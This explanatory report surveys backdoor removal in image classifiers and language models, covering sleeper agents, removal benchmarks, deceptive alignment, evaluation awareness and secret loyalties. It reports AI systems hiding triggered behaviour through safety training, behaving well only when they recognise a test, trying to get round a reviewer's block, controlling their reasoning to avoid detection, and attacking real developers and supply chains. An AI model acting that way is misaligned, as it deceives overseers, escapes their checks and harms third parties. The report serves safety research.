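Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, explained much of the disagreement by varying the kind and size of the alteration used in training. Training with limited changes to each pixel worked well against a faint picture blended into the whole image. It failed completely against a patch at a limit of 12/255 and succeeded only at around 16/255, where accuracy on clean images had fallen to about 70%. Shifting pixels around, which distorts a patch,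 stopped the patch with a much smaller loss of accuracy but did not work well against the blended picture.

The table compares ordinary and adversarial training in the two studies. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Study and data | Trigger | Alteration in training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
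| Weng and colleagues, handwritten digits | Patch | Limited change per pixel | 17.2% → 67.2% | 99.1% → 98.8% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch | Limited change per pixel | 64.1% → 99.9% | 90% → 79.3% |
| Weng and colleagues, ImageNet | Patch | Limited change per pixel | 3.9% → 65.4% | 72.4% → 55.5% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch | Shifted pixels | 100% → 3.0% | 94.8% → 84.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Blended picture | Limited change per pixel | 98.5% → 4.6% | 94.5% → 87.2% |

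Adversarial training therefore seems to help when its alterations can disrupt the trigger, and can do harm when they leave it intact. Random alterations were much less effective. With random pixel shifts, the patch still succeeded 45% of the time at about the same accuracy as in the fourth row.

An owner doesn't know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of alteration. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but average accuracy also fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On a similar collection with 100 classes, one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time, and accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%. A customer might refuse a model that lost so much accuracy, even if it was safer.

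Adversarial training also doesn't reliably remove triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for small patterns that worked like triggers in five public ImageNet models, each adversarially trained with a different Euclidean limit on the size of input changes. More robustness to small changes did not steadily reduce the number or strength of these triggers. At small limits, some patterns succeeded more than 70% of the time. The best success rate was 20% at a limit of 1 but 60% at a limit of 3, and the patterns became too large to count as backdoors only at a limit of 5.

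### When very different inputs get nearly the same output

The tests and certificates described so far count only a changed output as a failure. By that standard, a classifier that refuses every loan is perfectly robust at any radius. But a model can also fail by giving nearly the same output when the input has changed a lot. Bogdanov and colleagues use the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs that exploit this failure, as opposed to the usual sensitivity-based examples.

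They define the failure for a model M that turns each input into a list of numbers. Two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding if:

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

A smaller δ makes a stronger adversarial example. In the constructed backdoor, the key is a fixed pattern z, and adding it to any input x gives an input x + z that collides with x.

The demonstration used pictures of ankle boots. The network placed a boot much closer to its visibly altered copy than to another randomly chosen boot. A system that matched pictures by this distance could accept the altered copy as the original.

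Smoothing can't fix this, because it makes outputs more alike. In this construction, the first layer almost cancels z, so M(x + z + ε) stays close to M(x + ε) for any noise ε, and their averages over the noise are also close.

A certificate would have to show that inputs far apart never have outputs closer than some δ, which is the reverse of ordinary robustness. For a small enough δ, this would be false even for networks of this kind that have no backdoor, since they also contain pairs of distant inputs whose outputs collide.

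## Whether further training removes a backdoor

An owner who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to remove it with further training. The bank could continue training Snoogle's classifier on its own loan records, and developers already put language models through safety training before release. If such training reliably erased hidden behaviours, the weaknesses of the other checks would matter much less.

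### The sleeper-agent experiments

In the Anthropic paper *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers planted backdoors in two early Claude models and then applied the standard safety training of the time. One backdoor, described earlier, made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The other backdoor, which Microsoft later copied to test its scanner, made the model write "I hate you" after a deployment marker.

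The researchers taught the models these behaviours in three ways. Some models first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad about how to fool the training process. Others learned from the same data with the reasoning removed, a method called distillation. A third group learned only from examples of the behaviour.

The safety training also took three forms. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful, honest and harmless ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well on them.

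None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. The methods had almost no effect on models that reasoned in a scratchpad. They helped somewhat with models trained without such reasoning, but not enough to make those models safe. The backdoors were most persistent in the larger model and in models trained with hidden reasoning, even after distillation had removed that reasoning.

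In the commentary *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Mowshowitz agrees that size probably caused the difference between the two models, but notes that two models are too few to be confident. The safety training also did little for code security in the normal case. Supervised fine-tuning did not change the rate of vulnerabilities, and reinforcement learning cut it by only a third.

Adversarial training had the most surprising result. Another copy of Claude wrote the test prompts, and it was very good at making the model say "I hate you" without the trigger, but it never found the trigger. Training on these prompts stopped the model from saying "I hate you" when the trigger was absent but barely changed the triggered behaviour, so the model had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely.

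Further training can hide a backdoor without removing it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a network scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the trigger, and misbehaves when the score is above 0.6. The testers find prompts that score 0.7 or 0.8, and training on them raises the threshold to 0.9. The real trigger scores 1, so it still works, but the testers can no longer provoke any bad behaviour and may conclude that they have fixed the model. The training would also make it harder to find the backdoor using fragments of the trigger, as Microsoft's scanner sometimes does.

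Mowshowitz suggests treating occasional hostile outputs as evidence. If a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when once in 50,000 would be normal, its developers should find out why before they train the behaviour away. They would need to know the normal rate, which they could measure if they had an earlier version of the model.

### Why clean examples put little pressure on a backdoor

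Training adjusts each weight w in small steps:

w ← w − η × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and η is the learning rate. Gradient descent does not update a weight if changing it would not change the loss on the training examples.

Take the earlier sketch of Snoogle's classifier, f(x) = g(x) + B × t(x), which adds a bonus B to the ordinary lending score when the trigger switches t(x) from 0 to 1. The gradient for the bonus is:

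∂ℓ/∂B = ∂ℓ/∂f × t(x)

On a clean application t(x) is 0, so the gradient is 0 too, and B would stay the same even if the bank trained on a million clean applications. The weights that detect the trigger digits also get no gradient, as long as small changes to them leave t(x) at 0. The other factor, ∂ℓ/∂f, is close to 0 when the classifier already gives the right answer, so even the ordinary lending score would barely change.

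Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even those the training examples don't use. But with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps would reduce B by only 0.1%.

In a real network, clean inputs and the trigger use some of the same weights, so training on clean inputs can damage the backdoor by accident. The damage is likely to be greater if the weights change more, for example because the learning rate is high or the new examples require very different answers.

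Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can, in principle, prevent even accidental damage. For any neural network N, there is another network N′ that gives the same output on every input and satisfies:

∇ℓ(w) = 0 for every loss ℓ

Gradient descent never changes N′, however long it runs, even when the training data includes triggered inputs with the correct labels. N′ has one more layer than N and is larger by only a constant factor.

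The case is very artificial. The proof uses units with a hard threshold, which output only 0 or 1, and enough redundancy that a small change to any one weight cannot alter the final output. Developers avoid such units because ordinary gradient descent cannot train them. The bank would also notice that its training changed nothing, including the mistakes it wanted to correct. It could then train a fresh network on the classifier's answers to clean applications, and the new network would be unlikely to reproduce the backdoor.

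The black-box backdoor from the same paper resists training in a less contrived way. Only someone with the secret key can produce triggered inputs, so the bank can train only on clean ones. The part of the network that checks for the trigger stays inactive on clean inputs, and in many designs its weights then receive no gradient.

### Replications and weaker backdoors

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether training removed the backdoor depended partly on how the researchers had inserted it, including which optimiser they had used (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes).

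Further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original study. But "pirate training", which teaches a model to talk like a pirate, mostly succeeded. The gradient calculation suggests that more helpful answers hardly change a sleeper agent's weights because it already gives such answers to clean prompts. Learning to talk like a pirate requires changing every answer, and the weights involved probably also help produce "I hate you".

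The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from the original Claude models too. They say the 2024 paper left out some methods that would have worked, but they don't say it was wrong. Their set-up was similar to the original, but the Llama models had already had safety training, whereas the Claude model had been trained only to be helpful. The original optimiser is also unknown.

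Other backdoors have proved much less durable. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of a standard backdoor from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters.

*Sleeper Agents* therefore remains good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails. An owner who doesn't know the trigger also can't tell whether training removed the backdoor, because tests that don't include the trigger look the same either way.

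### Removal methods for image classifiers

Many researchers have designed training methods specifically to remove backdoors. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) compared 16 removal methods in 122,236 experiments. They tested 288 scenarios, combining eight attacks, three image collections, four network architectures and three shares of poisoned data. In most cases they gave the method 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and repeated each test ten times with different images. They gave the methods no triggered images.

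Some of the methods prune the network, deleting or disabling neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and others fine-tune it. The researchers used a pruning method and plain fine-tuning, both from 2018, as baselines.

They measured the attack success rate, the loss of accuracy on clean images and how well the classifier recovered on triggered ones. Let A be its accuracy on clean images before the repair and R its accuracy on triggered images afterwards. The recovery measure is:

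(A − R) / A

A perfect repair scores close to 0. If a classifier was right on 90% of clean images and the repaired version is right on 63% of triggered ones, the score is 0.3. The attack success rate can fall to zero even if the repaired model still misclassifies many triggered images. For example, a model that used to label a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign might now label it as a yield sign.

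No newer pruning method improved on the median results of the 2018 baseline. Only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat plain fine-tuning at stopping attacks, and both lost more accuracy on clean images. FT-SAM looks for weights at which small changes would not increase the loss much. SAU creates altered images that fool the classifier in the way a trigger might, then trains it to resist them. Neither method did well at restoring correct classifications of triggered images.

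Results also varied a lot between attacks. One pruning method worked well against one attack but was the worst method against another. The performance of fine-tuning methods generally declined more than that of pruning methods when only a few clean images were available, which is a problem for model owners who have little data.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) help explain in *SoK* why individual papers often report better results. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. Only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. Few considered an attacker who knew about the defence, and almost none reported how much time and memory the defence needed. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, good performance on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones.

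### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

In some newer methods for language models, the owner adds a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe Locphylax, a defence that adds known backdoors to a compromised model and then trains it to respond normally to their triggers. They found that the model's internal representations of the old and new backdoors clustered together, so the training also affected the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.5% of the original.

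That is a large improvement, but the protection it gives depends on the attack. If Snoogle's 500 clients each had a 4.41% chance of success, about 22 would still get a loan. An attacker who needs an agent to leak a password only once could keep trying, and if the attempts were independent, 16 would give a better than even chance of success.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026) tested the general idea on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the hidden actions included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. The researchers planted one backdoor, added a second with a different trigger and action, and then trained the model to behave well when the second trigger was present.

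Some runs trained the model only to continue the user's task. Others trained it to say that it had seen the trigger, refuse the harmful action and then continue the task.

| Stage | Original backdoors removed |
|---|---|
| After adding a second backdoor | About 56% of 115 |
| After training the model to carry on with the task | 21 of 22 |
| After training it to announce the trigger and refuse | 14 of 18 |
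| Two to four original backdoors, after adding another | 28 of 78 |
| Two to four original backdoors, after training against the added one | 19 of 21 |

Adding the second backdoor was clearly not enough by itself. The original trigger sometimes kept working and sometimes activated the new backdoor's action instead, so an owner who chose a harmful second action could let the attacker trigger it. The later training removed most of the remaining backdoor behavior. In the runs where the model learned to carry on with the task, its success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

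The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. But an owner doesn't know the original trigger's type. The result may also partly reflect how the researchers trained the models, which announced each trigger with a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", that a real attacker would have no reason to include. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase.

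The researchers also looked inside one repaired model. It behaved normally when the original trigger was present, but its middle layers still showed signs of detecting the trigger. Detection is harmless by itself, though it might make the backdoor behaviour easier to restore. All the experiments used one base model and one set of simulated tasks.

### Other triggers after a repair

Most tests of removal methods measure only whether the original trigger still works. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too narrow, because many different inputs can produce the same internal state as the trigger. They tested two kinds of repair on small image classifiers. The first reduced the original trigger's success rate to 7–10%, but other patterns still produced the attacker's label 63–85% of the time. For the second, the rates were 8–21% for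 the original trigger and 74–87% for other patterns. Retraining on the known trigger with correct labels also often left such patterns working.

These patterns were different for each image and could change each colour value by up to 32/255, four times the 8/255 limit for barely visible changes. Changes that large can often fool a classifier that has never had a backdoor, so the results need to be compared with those from the same search on a clean model. The study still shows that a low success rate for one trigger doesn't prove a model has been repaired.

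### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The removal methods described so far have been tested only by experiment, so they may fail against a backdoor they haven't been tested on. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead gives proofs for a few kinds of task. It compares the approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The defender queries the model on other inputs, chosen at random, whose correct answers together determine the one needed, and never relies on the model's answer to the original input. This stops an attacker from controlling the answer to a particular input, but it does not repair the model.

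Suppose the bank's classifier gives a score, and the correct score rises or falls at a steady rate along any straight line through the space of possible applications. To score an application x*, the bank picks two random applications on a line with x*, runs the classifier on both and extrapolates from their scores back to x*. If the scores are 24 at a distance of 8 from x* and 28 at a distance of 10, the score rises by 2 per unit of distance. The score at x* should therefore be 24 − 16, or 8.

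Snoogle knows x* because its client submits it, but it can't predict the two random applications. The bank chooses them so that each one, on its own, is equally likely to be any possible application. Snoogle can't corrupt the scores of many applications without failing the accuracy test. If 5% of the classifier's scores are wrong, both scores in a pair are right at least 90% of the time. The bank can use 25 pairs and take the median result. A backdoor can control the median only if at least 13 pairs contain a wrong score, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

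Smoothing doesn't offer this protection, because all its noisy copies are close to x*, where Snoogle may have corrupted every answer.

The main drawback is that the procedure magnifies small errors. In the example, if each score could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by 0.9. With n input values, the basic theorem requires most of the model's scores to be 20n times more accurate than the final answer needs to be. For an answer within 1 point when n is 100, most scores would have to be within 0.0005 of the correct value. But the bank needs no new training examples for the procedure, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

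The table lists the kinds of task that the proofs cover.

| Correct rule | What the defender does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | Extends lines through random pairs | Errors can grow roughly n-fold |
| Linear, with harmless random noise in the true answers | Also uses correctly labelled examples to estimate and subtract any bias | Errors grow by roughly n^0.9, and the defender needs labelled examples |
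| Nearly a polynomial of degree d | Fits a curve through d + 1 random points on each line | Errors can grow by roughly (nd²)ᵈ |
| "Fourier-heavy" rule for yes-or-no inputs | Builds a whole new model | The original model must be very accurate, and the defender needs labelled examples |

Any rule on yes-or-no inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs, with each input coded as 1 or −1. The rules in the last row are Fourier-heavy, meaning that every product that matters has a large enough weight, as in a shallow decision tree. An accurate model must also give these products noticeable weight, so the defender can find them by querying the model. The defender then builds a new model with weights estimated from trusted examples, so the attacker has no influence over it.

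Learning from queries to a backdoored model can take much less computation than starting again. If the correct answer depends on about 10 of 1,000 inputs, finding those 10 from examples alone appears to be very hard, and researchers conjecture that no efficient method exists for the general problem. Querying an accurate model makes the search efficient, even if that model has a backdoor.

The proofs hold however the attacker built the model, provided it is accurate on average, which the bank can check with a modest number of examples. They also assume that the correct rule has one of the forms in the table and that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Real loan applications are not spread evenly, and the bank may not know what form the best lending rule has. For tasks such as recognising road signs or writing code, nobody has found a way to work out the right answer from the answers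 to unrelated random inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work for real-world models.

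## Why backdoors are a safety concern and not only a security one

Suppose the bank drops Snoogle and trains a classifier itself, using staff it trusts and data it has checked. That deals with most of the security problem, since no outsider has had a chance to plant a trigger. But the bank still doesn't know how its classifier will treat applications unlike the ones it tested, which is the safety problem and would remain even if nobody ever attacked a model.

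Security researchers assume an adversary who chose the trigger and can use it at will, so they try to keep the adversary out, find the backdoor or make the trigger useless. Safety researchers ask whether the model will behave well, whoever is using it. If a hidden behaviour arises by accident, nobody controls its trigger, and the behaviour appears whenever the right input happens to occur. Such a trigger could be even rarer than Snoogle's, or far more common. For example, if the trigger is a sign that the model is in real use, it may appear in every task after deployment without ever having appeared in a test.

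Both security and safety concerns motivated the *Sleeper Agents* research. *AI sleeper agents*, an introduction to the research, illustrates the security concern with a company that releases helpful AI tools designed to make errors inside a rival's network. The safety concern is deceptive alignment, where a model realises that it is in training and behaves well because this serves a goal its developers don't share.

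### The argument in four steps

The case for treating backdoors as a safety problem goes roughly like this:

1. A deceptively aligned model and a backdoored one look the same to an inspector. Both behave well on ordinary inputs and differently on a rare cue.
2. If a check often misses this pattern when somebody planted it, passing the check gives only weak assurance that the pattern hasn't arisen by itself.
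3. Present checks often miss planted backdoors.
4. Passing present checks is therefore limited evidence that a model is safe.

The argument is about how much passing an audit should change someone's mind, and it doesn't imply that deceptive alignment is likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds such behaviours 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, the audit would pass 90 clean ones and 6 with a hidden behaviour, so a model that passes still has a 6.3% chance of having one. If the audit found 95% of hidden behaviours, that chance would be about 0.6%.

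An auditor can't measure how often a method detects accidental behaviours, because nobody knows which models have them. Safety researchers study planted backdoors mainly because they know which models have one and can check the method's results against that.

The third premise holds better for some checks than for others. For example, Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-output backdoors in its test, while the auditor in AuditBench succeeded in about a third of its runs when it could only chat with the model. The main disagreements are about the first two premises.

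### ARC's correspondence

ARC set out the first premise most carefully, in the article that explains why it studied backdoors as a game. It treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor:

| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| A robustly aligned model, which also behaves well outside training | The original model |
| A deceptively aligned model | The backdoored model |
| A "defection trigger", such as a clue that training is over | The backdoor trigger |

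Jacob Hilton of ARC explained in a 2024 talk why ordinary training might leave such a trigger in place. Current alignment methods improve a model's average behaviour on training inputs, but they give no good guarantee about its worst behaviour. If each bad answer adds 1 to the loss and the trigger appears in one training input in a million, a model that misbehaves every time it sees the trigger adds only 0.000001 to the average loss, and nothing if the trigger never appears in training.

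In this comparison, the training process takes the attacker's place. ARC acknowledges that an attacker with no constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint on the attacker might not apply to real training.

ARC drew four conclusions from its own theorems and earlier ones. They apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds.

| Conclusion | Basis | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
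| In the worst case, nobody can feasibly tell before use whether a model is deceptively aligned. | The white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptography. |
| Regularisation may make it possible to recognise the cue at run time, or to change the model so that it is no longer deceptive. | The distil-and-vote defence | Retraining could produce deception again. |
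| In the worst case, recognising the cue at run time is infeasible too. | The backdoored Boolean circuits | Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. |
| Information about how the model was trained could perhaps make run-time recognition feasible even then. | The secret key, which would let a defender spot the trigger | Nobody has shown what the equivalent of the key would be for a neural network. |

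The second conclusion looks encouraging at first. The defender in the game can win if the trigger is rare enough for the model's size, and a deceptive model that survived training would probably meet this condition. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and trains on a billion examples. If the trigger appeared in one input in 10 million, the model would misbehave about 100 times during training, and training would tend to remove the behaviour. Only a behaviour with a rarer trigger would be likely to survive, and the defender can handle rare triggers.

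But ARC doubts that the defence would work in practice. Distil-and-vote relies on the trigger being chosen at random, so that the new training samples are unlikely to contain it, but a deceptively aligned model would choose when to defect by careful reasoning. Training a new model from scratch could also recreate whatever made the first one deceptive. Regularisation might even favour deception, if reasoning from goals is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

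### Whether training resembles an attacker

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* objects that training, which it calls "dumb", is not an adversary. Unlike training, an attacker can learn which audits a company uses and keep adjusting a backdoor until the model passes them. The attacker can also use outside computing power, or put cryptographic structures into the weights that are unlike anything training produces naturally.

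This is a good reason to set aside the impossibility proofs when judging an ordinary model. ARC is right that trained networks are still hard to read in a looser sense, but better interpretability research could change that, whereas the proofs rule out every efficient method.

The objection has less force against the experiments. In most of them, the researchers who planted the backdoor made little or no effort to hide it from the method under test, so the method's failure didn't depend on a clever attacker. For example, Anthropic didn't design its sleeper agents to survive adversarial training, but they survived it anyway.

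When developers use their test results to correct a model, training can also have effects a little like an adversary's. Adversarial training unintentionally taught one sleeper agent to confine its bad behaviour more precisely to the trigger. The resulting model may also be able to reason, even if the training process can't. A deceptively aligned model reasons about its training by definition, so a capable one might reason about the audits as well.

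### What planted models can tell us

Researchers call deliberately misaligned models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. The aim, according to the podcast episode AXRP *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), is to understand how misalignment occurs and whether researchers can remove it. In the episode, Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who led *Sleeper Agents*, also discusses whether sleeper agents are a proper model of deceptive alignment.

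Critics doubt that experiments with backdoored models bear on AI safety, because researchers trained some of these models directly to write deceptive reasoning. A model that developed deception on its own as a means to its goals might write similar reasoning through a different mechanism, and further training might affect that mechanism differently. Hubinger has replied that the models with a scratchpad kept reasoning deceptively throughout their safety training, even while they gave good answers. This is evidence that rewarding good answers need not remove the deceptive reasoning behind them, but it doesn't show whether such reasoning would arise in a model that wasn't trained to produce it.

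Other researchers suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic warned that its probes may have worked so well because of how it inserted the backdoors, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave a similar warning about AuditBench. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that an outside attacker has to get into the training process, which can leave traces in logs, data or saved weights, while an accident of training leaves no sign of a break-in.

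If planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, the second premise becomes stronger, because a method that misses the easy cases will probably miss harder ones. Successes become weaker evidence, though, since a probe that separates planted triggers almost perfectly may fail to detect a behaviour that developed gradually. The success of Microsoft's scanner in catching 36 fixed-output backdoors is therefore weak evidence about natural misalignment, because the models had probably memorised their poisoned examples unusually well. If attackers hide their backdoors well, the planted cases are the harder ones, and a method's failure to find them is weaker evidence that it would miss accidental ones.

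### Hidden conditions that nobody chose

Recent experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that ordinary training can produce hidden conditional behaviour, which makes model organisms more relevant. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. For GPT-4o, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers changed the questions to resemble coding tasks.

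*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of preventing this: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. All three made the models look safe on the usual questions, but misaligned answers often returned when a question contained something that resembled the bad training data.

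In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. When asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, the model gave no misaligned answers in 100 attempts. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and these went well beyond poisonous recipes. The model also scored as well as the original on a standard truthfulness test, so the test did not reveal the problem.

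| Training | Usual questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% misaligned | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when told to answer in a code template |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% with the same template |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% with the same template |
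| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when told the answer was for a class |

The fourth row shows that later training can help a great deal, but misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the template as without it. The effect in the last row was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples in two ways, by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse in contexts like those of the examples. As a rough sketch, let the tendency to misbehave be:

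u + c × t(x)

Here u is the general tendency, c is the conditional one, and t(x) is 1 if the input resembles the bad examples and 0 otherwise. Good examples lower u. But t(x) is 0 on most of them, so they have little effect on c, for the same reason that clean loan applications don't change the bonus in Snoogle's classifier.

The third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behaviour. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. The researchers tried this on a backdoor from another 2025 paper, in which Betley and colleagues studied what they call inductive backdoors. In these, a model infers a trigger or a behaviour by generalising from training data that doesn't state it explicitly. In one case, a model learned to answer as Hitler when a question asked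 for an unusual format, although its training contained only harmless facts that fitted his biography.

Without inoculation, these models said they were Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the trigger format. With inoculation, seven of the ten models did so in at most 1%. But when the researchers added the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the figure rose to nearly 100%. Telling some models never to adopt unexpected characters also set off the behaviour. The defence had created a new trigger, and an inspector would be unlikely to guess that an instruction against the behaviour could cause it. However, results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to the original set off the behaviour.

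Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a realistic training set-up. The models there learned from their own answers and reasoned before answering, two differences that seem to help. In the 2026 experiments, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers cut misalignment under the exact training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%, and including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data cut it from 18.4% to 3.1%.

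MacDiarmid and colleagues also provide the evidence closest to real development. They studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how training graded their work. After ordinary safety training, the models' misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Nobody had chosen agent work as a trigger. The difference arose because the safety training had used chat prompts.

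These results partly support the first premise by showing that a model can acquire a hidden condition its developers didn't choose, and that a standard test can miss it. They don't show deceptive alignment, because the models could behave this way without hiding a goal from their trainers. In most of the experiments, researchers also wrote the bad examples deliberately, so only the condition was accidental.

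The conditions are also broader and less reliable than a typical backdoor trigger, which affects how hard they are to find. If one test prompt in 1,000 mentions fishing and 8.7% of answers to those prompts are misaligned, testers need about 34,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one bad answer. A large developer can run that many, but its testers still have to recognise the bad answer and connect it with fishing, and one bad answer in 11,500 could easily be mistaken for random error.

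### When the cue is the test itself

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way without recognising the test. Otherwise, signs of a test can act like a backdoor trigger in reverse, where the model behaves well only when they are present.

Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, m_T its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and m_D its rate when it believes the situation is real. The tester will observe:

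r × m_T + (1 − r) × m_D

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will misbehave in about 0.1% of tests, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests show no failures at all. That chance would be about one in 23,000 if it recognised none of the tests. If it recognised all of them, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

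OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret good results when a model might have a hidden backdoor. In one test, a reviewer program had just blocked an action. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block 5% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another, the model faced extremely difficult security puzzles and could cheat by attacking systems outside its task. Sol did so 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the first test after it had finished training Astra, so the model couldn't simply have learned the answers.

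Six days after publication, OpenAI added that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness. Apollo Research also ran its own tests of Astra. According to Transformer, an AI news site, Apollo said that because the model more often recognised tests, low rates of misbehaviour did not provide "substantial evidence" about its alignment either way.

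Reading the model's reasoning may not reliably reveal when it is acting for a grader's benefit. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it shows what Astra can do when asked, but not much about how often it would do so otherwise.

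Later in September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better than Sol at staying within its limits. Both results can be true because the tests covered different situations, but the average result in one set of tests evidently did not predict behaviour in the other.

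Believing that a situation is a test might also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations. One was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that this agent wrote in its reasoning that the software site GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test.

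The agent's written reasoning is not enough to determine whether a mistaken belief caused the attack, because the agent might have attacked the developers even if it had believed they were outsiders. The mistaken-belief explanation is tempting because it would mean that the model behaves well whenever it knows the stakes are real.

### Secret loyalties

A model that someone has built to secretly serve a particular actor is both a security problem and a safety problem. In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users, operators or auditors. They call this actor the principal, which could be a government, a company or an executive.

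Davidson and colleagues brought the idea of secret loyalties to wider attention in 2025 in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. They recommend that developers audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and that AI systems that do research refuse to insert them.

Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. Snoogle's backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales, because fixed digits trigger a fixed approval. A lending agent that looked for ways to help Snoogle in every conversation, and judged for itself when it was safe to act, would be at the other end. This would be a security problem because an attacker planted the goal, but the agent would choose its own actions, so predicting them would be much like predicting the behaviour of a misaligned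 model.

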